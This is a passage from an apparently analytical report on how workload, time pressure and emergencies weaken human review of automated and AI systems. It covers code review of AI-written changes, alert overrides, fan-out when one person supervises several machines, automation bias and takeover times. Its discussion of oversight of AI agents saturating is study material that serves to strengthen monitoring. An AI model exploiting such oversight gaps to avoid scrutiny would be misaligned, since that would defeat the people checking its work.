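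Selective checking can still be the best use of scarce time. Suppose a reviewer could pick out 100 of the 400 cases in the example at a glance, and these contained 30 of the 40 errors. Spending four minutes on each of them and none on the rest would miss about 21 errors, compared with 31 when every case gets a minute. If the glance were no better than chance, checking 50 cases thoroughly and approving the other 350 unchecked would miss about 36 errors, which is worse than spreading the time evenly. An employer who relies on triage therefore needs to test whether the warning signs predict errors.

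Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit the model behind these results to data from any workplace. They treat the reviewers as a single pool, whereas in many organisations a few senior people are the bottleneck. Their model gives a reason to expect checking to become shallower under load, but observation is needed to measure how much shallower.

### Backlogs in reviewing AI-written code

Software teams usually ask a colleague to review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. AI agents have made changes much easier to write. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a figure from GitHub, the code-hosting service, that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

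*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year while the average size of a change roughly doubled. Those figures imply about three times as much code to review per developer. The share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The load per reviewer doubled, automated reviews came to cover more pull requests than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

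However, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or the human reviews had been catching few faults that lead to a reversal. Some faults may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. An approval without comments is weak evidence that the reviewer skipped the review, because a sound change may need no comment. The study clearly shows that workload moved reviewing from people to machines, but not that the code got worse.

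Code reviewers report shallower checks. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% found it easier. In the same comparison, 47% said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often, and 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing. Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those with heavy review loads may have been more likely to respond.

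Most respondents said AI tools made their own reviewing faster and better, yet those who used them had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. Even so, the tools had evidently not removed the backlog.

The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) from Faros, a developer analytics company, gives larger numbers. In its data on 22,000 developers, median review time rose about fivefold, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. The second figure is hard to interpret because the share of pull requests merged without review could be unchanged if the total number also grew.

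By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that public projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month it covered. Reviewers looked at a smaller share of the agents' pull requests, though that share was rising. Where projects merged changes without review, they did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which looks like triage by risk. The two sets of findings are compatible, because an overloaded team can either let changes wait or stop reading some of them. A short queue may therefore mean either that reviewers are keeping up or that they are leaving some changes unread.

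AI-written code changes can also take more effort to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The 239 practitioners they surveyed were willing to review such code when it came with a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person accountable for it. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the author could have explained.

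Meta responded by automating the review of changes that software had scored as low-risk. The system has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the rate of serious incidents was one-fiftieth as high. This suggests that the risk scores can separate safer changes from riskier ones, which selective checking requires. It doesn't show that the automated reviewer is better than a person, because Meta gave it the safest changes.

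### Too many warnings

Each alert in a hospital's prescribing software is also a small case to check. Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and go ahead with the prescription. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also cites a finding that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient encounter produced more of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts can become automatic, as in approval fatigue.

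A high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are missing dangers. At one medical centre described in the review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found that 92% were clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 92% of them, while one who dismissed every alert unread would have overridden 100% and missed about four important warnings per admission. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily.

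The reasons for overrides are more informative than the override rate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which may well be good practice. Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears when a doctor opens a patient's medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it.

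Clinicians seem to override alerts less often when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 such alerts, but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency departments to 57% in rheumatology. A hospital that set one acceptable override rate for everyone would ignore differences in patients and treatments that may justify the variation.

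### Harder cases and interruptions

Workload also depends on how much each case demands. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each scenario included one medicine that would harm the patient. The software gave correct alerts in a third of the scenarios and no alerts in another third. In the remaining third, it failed to flag the harmful medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the software's drug reference.

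Automation bias led students both to miss harmful prescriptions and to withhold safe medicines. They caught 51% of the harmful prescriptions when they had no alert system, 92% when the system correctly flagged them, and 22% when it failed to flag them. False alerts led them to withhold the safe medicine 64% of the time, compared with 7% when they had no alert system.

The researchers also varied the workload. Simple scenarios contained six pieces of information and three medicines, while complex ones contained 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. In some of the simple scenarios, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruption made automation bias worse. With faulty alerts, students missed 79% of harmful prescriptions in simple scenarios, 79% in interrupted ones and 75% in complex ones. Complexity had a significant effect only when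 there were no alerts, where students withheld a safe medicine in 12.5% of complex scenarios and 3.3% of simple ones.

Lyell and colleagues suspect that their manipulation was too weak. Students without alerts missed nearly half of the harmful prescriptions even in simple scenarios, which left little room to see an effect of difficulty. After an interruption, students had ample time to resume, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. They also had no patients waiting. The experiment is good evidence that faulty alerts mislead inexperienced prescribers, but it provides little evidence about doctors on a crowded ward. In an earlier study that Lyell and colleagues cite, people monitoring a system did worse when the task was more complex.

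### One person supervising several machines

Fan-out is the number of similar machines that one person can supervise at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the formula to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to set it right. If a warehouse robot can run for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 10.

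With ten robots, the operator is busy every minute, so the formula works only if the robots need help in turn. If they need it at random moments, and interventions vary in length around the same one-minute average, a standard queueing calculation shows that a robot that needs help waits two minutes on average. With five robots the average wait is still about half a minute, which may be harmless in a warehouse but is far too long for a driverless car in trouble. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to recall what each machine was doing, and it fails completely when a shared fault sets off every alarm at once.

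In experiments, the practical limit for one operator was around ten simple robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though the limit probably depends heavily on the task. Other work cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* found that one operator could command eight to 12 robots.

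Supervising several machines at once can reduce quality somewhat, even when there are fewer than the most one person can handle. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots through cluttered scenes, either one at a time or four at once. Guiding four at once cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots succeeded slightly less often and waited an average of 15 seconds for human input.

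AI agents make interaction time hard to predict, because the supervisor may have to read a long record to find what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a fault became visible was 67% of the run. A supervisor who reads only the last few steps will often see the symptom but not its cause. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and a check takes two minutes, the fan-out is 16. If the supervisor has to read back through the record and the check takes ten minutes, the fan-out is four. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene"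 among the failures to expect when agents work together.

### Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer

Software could also adjust for how many cases a reviewer has already checked. In a method called learning to defer, an AI system decides some cases itself and passes others to a human expert. Earlier versions treated the expert's accuracy as constant. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system that also counts the cases the expert has handled in the session and passes on fewer when it predicts that their accuracy has fallen. On four sets of images, the system was more accurate than existing methods that gave the expert the same share of cases.

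The researchers ran these tests on a simulated expert, with no human participants. They assumed that the expert's accuracy would rise during a short warm-up, peak, and then fall along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one version, accuracy started at 90%, rose to 100% and fell towards 70%. In another, it started at 80%, rose to 95% and fell towards 50%. The researchers took the curve's general shape from psychology research, but chose the starting level, peak, floor, timing and steepness themselves rather than measuring them in real reviewers. They also tested the system on unfamiliar fatigue patterns, which were simulated too.

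The simulation's other assumptions matter just as much. Every case tires the simulated expert equally, whether easy or hard. The expert does not recover during a session, so a break has no effect. The expert's errors are random and unrelated to the difficulty of the image.

Real reviewers' accuracy may follow a very different curve. The mammogram readers in England showed no such decline, so a system designed for a collapse in their accuracy would have taken cases away from them unnecessarily. Before using this method, a hospital would need to measure how its own readers' accuracy changes with caseload, using cases whose correct answers it knows. It would also have to decide whether the software should be allowed to settle difficult cases without human review late in a shift.

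## Time pressure on each decision

A long queue can leave a reviewer too little time for each decision, but so can a legal deadline, a countdown or a bleeding patient, even when there are only a few cases. When an automated system has already supplied an answer, a hurried reviewer can stop looking for evidence and accept that answer with no further work, instead of having to guess.

### Why speed costs accuracy

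People can usually decide faster only by making more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. They often describe it with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance tips far enough towards one answer. Let v be the average rate at which evidence favours the correct answer, and a the distance the balance must move before the person decides. With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of a mistake is

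P(error) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2va))

A hurried person lowers a, which makes decisions quicker and mistakes more likely. We can treat a machine's recommendation as a head start, b, towards its answer. If the recommendation is wrong, the chance that the reviewer accepts it is

P(accept wrong) = (e^(2v(a+b)) − 1) ÷ (e^(4va) − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that v is 1, b is 0.5, and hurrying halves a from 1.5 to 0.75.

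| Reviewer | Mistakes without advice | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 5% | 13% | 98% |
| Hurried | 18% | 59% | 97% |

The head start covers a third of the distance to a decision for the unhurried reviewer and two-thirds for the hurried one. Hurrying therefore cuts the detection rate from 87% to 41%, but barely changes how often the reviewer accepts correct advice. If the machine is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy falls by only four percentage points.

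In the model, evidence arrives at a steady rate, but hurried people also search more narrowly. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that time pressure reduces vigilance, working memory and the use of available information. For example, a reviewer might read the machine's summary without opening the underlying file.

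### Hard limits and felt shortages

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to act as doctors and choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and others had no help or a mixture of these conditions. In an experiment with 316 people, some worked with timers on the screen and others without.

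| Help | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers | Poor advice followed, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86, 44 | 66%, 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76, 41 | 77%, 74% | 41%, 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79, 55 | 79%, 76% | 36%, 44% |

As in the model, people who saw the advice first lost little accuracy under time pressure but followed much more of the poor advice. The increase was smaller and less certain among people who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice.

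Participants had a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle and could continue after the timer ran out, yet those who saw the advice first used only 41 seconds on average. They were responding to a feeling that time was short, which can lead people to stop earlier than they have to. A hard limit, by contrast, ends the check whether or not the reviewer has finished.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, switching a timer on and off during the session did not reliably change how often participants followed poor advice that they saw first. Those who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it disappeared. An employer who drops a speed target may therefore not see more careful checking straight away.

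In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) found a similar rush among 302 people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer. When they earned a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds, they took about 20 seconds, compared with 30 when they had no limit, and their accuracy fell slightly.

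Under the time limit, participants whose advice came with a written explanation switched to correct advice less often after a wrong first answer. They also kept a correct first answer less often when the advice was wrong. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse performance to heavier reliance on the AI system, but heavier reliance alone should have made participants switch to correct advice more often. The participants seem instead to have lost sensitivity, meaning they became less able to tell good advice from bad.

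In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. When the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, participants disagreed with the reversed prediction 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25. Each person saw only two such cases at each time limit, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, extra time helped when people knew enough to spot the error and had nothing to gain by finishing early.

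### Experts against the clock

Most of these participants were crowdworkers, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images, which limited what they could do once it ran out.

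Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far the second estimate had moved from the first:

reliance = |second − first| ÷ (|second − first| + |second − AI|)

A value of 0 means the expert kept the original estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI system's. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017).

However, the countdown did not make the experts abandon a correct judgement more often. Wrong advice moved them from the right side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. Their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it), but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

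The rise in reliance may also be partly an artefact of how reliance was measured. People's estimates vary from one occasion to another even without advice, and the measure counts any such change as movement towards the AI system. Unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 15.3 points, compared with 13.6 without it. If hurried estimates also varied more at random, measured reliance would have risen even if the experts gave the advice no extra weight. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar rise, from 0.49 to 0.55, but apparently from the same 560 estimates, so it does not independently confirm the result. It also reports that the experts' average confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown to 3.63 with it.

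The AI system's estimates still reduced the experts' average error, to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown may not reproduce.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, the clinicians heard a report of about 90 seconds, then had another 30 seconds to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with an AI summary and recommendations as with no help, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

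The clinicians in the experiment seldom deferred to advice that came late. Recommendations appeared only at the end of the report, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. When wrong advice appeared, 2 of the 31 who had already answered correctly changed their answer. When correct advice appeared, 15 of the 66 who had answered wrongly changed theirs. An AI system that advises late may do little harm when it is wrong, but it also corrects few of the clinician's mistakes. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how time pressure changed the clinicians' decisions.

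### When more time increases reliance

Some experiments appear to contradict the idea that time pressure increases reliance on machines. Mastrianni and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues, who let people make a first judgement before showing them AI advice. People with more time to reconsider were more likely to accept the advice.

Anchoring, in which a person starts from an initial answer and adjusts too little, may explain these results if hurried people stick to whichever judgement came first. People with little time stayed close to the AI prediction in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, where they saw it first, but kept their own answer in Cao's experiments, where they gave it before seeing the advice. Asking reviewers to judge before they see the advice may therefore reduce deference under time pressure, but may also make them miss some good corrections.

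That explanation is incomplete, because in the alien puzzles, people who gave their own answer first also followed poor advice somewhat more often under time pressure. Their timer covered both stages, so they may have rushed their first answer and had little confidence in it.

Extra time may also do little to help people who start from a machine's answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to weigh seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a town should accept the polluter's offer. They had 10 or 30 minutes; people in an untimed trial had taken about 20. With 10 minutes, those who had a chatbot only at the beginning averaged 3.80 for their arguments, compared with 2.75 for those without one. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to do better, and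 those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

The participants were writing essays, not looking for machine errors, so this is only indirect evidence about review. It suggests that an employer who gives reviewers more time should also check whether they use it to read the original material.

### Higher stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people take more care when a mistake has more serious consequences. In the study, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures, and an AI system gave the right diagnosis in 28 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild, and they could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The other group heard that it was life-threatening, and they had a stricter accuracy target and could lose £4.50.

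The high-stakes group took longer over decisions made with AI advice, but was no more accurate and gave more wrong answers when the advice was wrong. When participants' first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

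When the stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice. When the stakes were high, the estimates imply that this advantage disappeared. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement or wanted to share responsibility with the AI system. But decision time was not randomised, and hard cases may take longer for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the two descriptions of the disease may have made little difference.

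Haduong and Smith found something similar when wrong answers cost participants $0.80. Participants spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy changed little. Extra effort helped little in both studies because participants had few ways to check the advice. In the hotel-review task, people working without help typically do little better than chance.

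### Deadlines in real institutions

Studies of patent examiners, drug regulators and food inspectors show how time affects human review when decisions have real consequences. The studies don't involve AI advice, but these reviewers also have to find faults in what someone else has submitted.

US patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an application on average, and the patent office expects them to work faster as they rise through the grades. In a 2017 study, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed examiners through promotions that typically cut the time per application by 10 to 15%. After promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the most time-consuming objections and granted more patents. The additional patents were below average in quality.

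Comparing each examiner's work before and after promotion rules out lasting differences in strictness between examiners, and the timing of the changes helps separate the effect of promotion from that of growing experience. But promotion also brings higher pay and, at senior grades, less supervision. So the study is strong evidence that promotion changes how examiners work, and fairly strong evidence that the shorter time allowance is the reason.

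The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines for new drugs since a 1992 law. Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and a colleague reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the analysis. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

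Approvals cluster before deadlines, which is good evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides. Whether haste caused the safety problems is less certain, because the drugs approved at the last minute are not a random sample. Difficult applications may both take longer to review and involve riskier drugs.

Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed about 12,000 food-safety inspections in three US states. Inspectors reported 3.7% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. The first result could reflect tiredness, while the second looks more like an effect of time pressure.

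Ibanez and Toffel allowed for differences between inspectors, premises and times of day, but nobody assigned the schedules at random. They also counted only the violations that inspectors reported. An inspector who wants to go home might fail to look in a storeroom, or might notice a minor fault and decide not to write it up, and the records don't show which happened.

### What seconds per case can show

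Time per case is a useful measure only if it captures time spent checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists as a US hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans for these clots that each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the average time per scan stayed at 3.6 hours. But that time runs from a doctor's order to the diagnosis, so it includes waiting. Radiologists could have halved the minutes they spent looking at each scan without visibly changing the 3.6-hour average.

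Patients' death rates also stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, though a small number of missed clots might not show up in them. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year but only 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that the radiologists may have learned when to trust the tool or begun to defer to it.

A reviewer with a low average time per case may clear easy cases in a moment and study others closely, but the average limits how many can get close study. The share of cases that received at least t seconds cannot exceed the average time in seconds divided by t. With Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denied claim, at most 1% of the claims could have had two minutes or more of a doctor's attention, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest.

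Cigna says its process uses simple code matching, not AI, for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and takes place after patients have received care. The brevity of the doctor's review still matters because a patient's file can contain a reason to pay that the codes miss, as the vitamin D test that an outside doctor later found justified shows. An average review of 1.2 seconds is therefore strong evidence that doctors did not judge medical need case by case, however accurate the matching. Appeals could correct some mistakes, but ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

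In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers described its use. According to the report, the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

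The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently verify each target. Because the 20-second figure comes from testimony, it is less certain than the Cigna figure, which comes from company records, and it may not describe every unit.

If the testimony is accurate, the content of the check is an even more serious problem than its length. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell whether a target is a man, but that check cannot show that he is a civilian the system has mistaken for a militant. Reviewers could spend longer on the same check and still miss nearly all such errors. To catch them, reviewers would need other intelligence about the person, time to examine it and permission to reject the target.

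A short review can be adequate when all the relevant evidence is on the screen, the reviewer knows what to look for and difficult cases can take longer. The experts who read mammograms in England met these conditions. They averaged about a minute per case, and their cancer detection rate stayed steady as they sped up. The pathologists were only slightly less accurate when they had 10 seconds, on a task that pathologists normally do by quick visual estimate. In both studies, the researchers could check the reviewers' answers against something more reliable, such as a later diagnosis or a verified cell count. An organisation that defends a short review time needs similar evidence from its own cases, including cases where the system was wrong.

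## Emergencies: sudden handovers, alarm floods and combined stress

In an emergency, an operator can't spend longer on a difficult case, because a tank keeps filling or a car keeps moving while they work out what is wrong. Several pressures also tend to occur together. An operator may be short of sleep, alone on a night shift and facing dozens of alarms when the system hands over control.

### The takeover time budget

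An operator who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The system then needs time to respond. The intervention succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(respond) ≤ T

where T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a tank will overflow 90 seconds after an alarm sounds, and that the valve that stops the flow takes 30 seconds to close.

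| Stage | Operator expecting trouble | Surprised operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 5 s | 10 s |
| Understand the cause | 15 s | 40 s |
| Decide to close the valve | 5 s | 15 s |
| Find and press the control | 5 s | 10 s |
| Wait for the valve to close | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 60 s | 105 s |

The surprised operator presses the control after 75 seconds, before the tank overflows, but the valve closes 15 seconds too late. The operator has the authority to intervene, a working control and the right diagnosis, but pressing the control can prevent the overflow only during the first 60 seconds. An auditor who checked only whether operators can and do intervene would find nothing wrong, because the log would show a correct override. A faster valve would help more than a louder alarm. If the valve took 10 seconds to close, it would be shut at 85 seconds, just in time to prevent the overflow.

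The budget also assumes that there is a warning to notice. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot detect when they have reached their limits, so they may never alert a human. Its example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. A driver in that position gets no alarm and has to realise from the road alone that the system has missed something.

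### Surprise and narrowed attention

A surprised operator spends most of the extra time understanding the problem. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening "situation awareness", which in Mica Endsley's widely used definition means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who has been watching passively may know that a pressure reading is high without knowing why, or how it will change in the next minute.

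Surprise makes this harder because the operator already has an explanation, usually that everything is normal, and must give it up before finding a better one. Stress can also narrow attention to whatever seems most urgent. That helps if the operator is looking at the right instrument, but otherwise the operator misses the evidence that would correct the mistake. The crew at Texas City, who kept relieving the pressure in a tower that was overfilling, may have had this problem as well as fatigue.

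### How quickly drivers take over

Automated driving provides the most measurements of emergency takeovers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments covering 4,556 participants. Each experiment measured the time from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

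Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had. People told to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds in another. A slow takeover can be a careful one, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats.

Comparisons within the same experiments show which conditions matter most:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
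|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to a visual warning, or used instead of it | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a second takeover is the most troubling, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a driver on the road may meet their first real emergency after months of uneventful travel. The overall average therefore probably understates how long drivers would take to respond in a real emergency.

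It also leaves out people who never responded, because they had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues stress that crashes depend on the slowest responses, not on the average. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If a manufacturer allowed 5 seconds because the average driver needs less than 3, about one driver in 20 would still respond too late. Allowing 7 seconds would reduce that to about one in 140.

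The measured takeover time also ends when the driver first intervenes, so it leaves out the rest of the recovery, including the car's response. Some of the drivers who took over fastest braked or steered dangerously hard. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Earlier reviews suggested that 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seemed adequate, but Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure from their data.

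*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies of cars that either require the driver to keep watching the road or let the driver look away until the car asks for help. Takeover alerts were associated with 65% shorter takeover times, and displays projected into the driver's line of sight with 15% shorter times. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from alerts, 0.58 seconds on average. Traffic was associated with faster takeovers in the review of 51 studies but slower ones in Zhang and colleagues' review. Busy roads may make drivers more alert while also giving them more to check. Both reviews indicate that a driver needs a clear request, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the situation.

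### Alarm floods

A control-room operator may have minutes rather than seconds to respond, but a flood of alarms can use up that time. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects operators to have time to carry out their response before the condition at the plant gets worse. Even an alarm that sounds early enough can fail this test if it arrives among a hundred others.

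The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the process industry's alarm benchmarks for one operator at one console. They come from international standards and guidance by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 10 minutes in normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes during an upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
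| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when fewer than 5 arrive in 10 minutes. The target alarm rate for normal running is based on an operator needing about 10 minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. About 80% of alarms should have low priority and only 5% high priority, since operators can't tell what to do first if every alarm is marked urgent.

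Plants have found these targets hard to meet. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that only about a third of 37 consoles had fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation. EEMUA has kept revising its guidance, most recently in *Alarm Systems* (2024), but the limits began as professional judgement and researchers tested them only later.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two such tests, both on a pipeline simulator. Students responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms per 10 minutes, and more slowly at 20. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per 10 minutes. At the lowest rate they spent 19 seconds on each alarm, which took up less than half of their time. At the highest they spent almost 26 seconds on each, or about 13 minutes of work every 10 minutes,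 so a queue formed. They kept up with the important alarms by neglecting low-priority ones.

These results suggest that the target of 10 alarms during an upset is cautious. But the participants only had to answer alarms, whereas real operators also control the plant, answer the telephone and direct colleagues. The consortium that commissioned the research includes plant operating companies, which would benefit from looser limits. Professionals were no faster than students at 10 alarms per 10 minutes but about twice as fast at 20, so testing them only under calm conditions would not have revealed their skill.

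The numbers don't transfer directly to other work. The IChemE Safety Centre says industries without large central control rooms need to set their own. A company whose staff supervise AI agents could use the same method, raising the alert rate in a simulation until people fall behind and setting a limit well below that point.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several units. Staff kept one of them, the catalytic cracker, running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people.

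In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator had about 128 every 10 minutes. At the 19 seconds per alarm that the professionals needed in the simulator, handling them all would have taken 87 minutes of work, but the two operators had only about 21 minutes between them.

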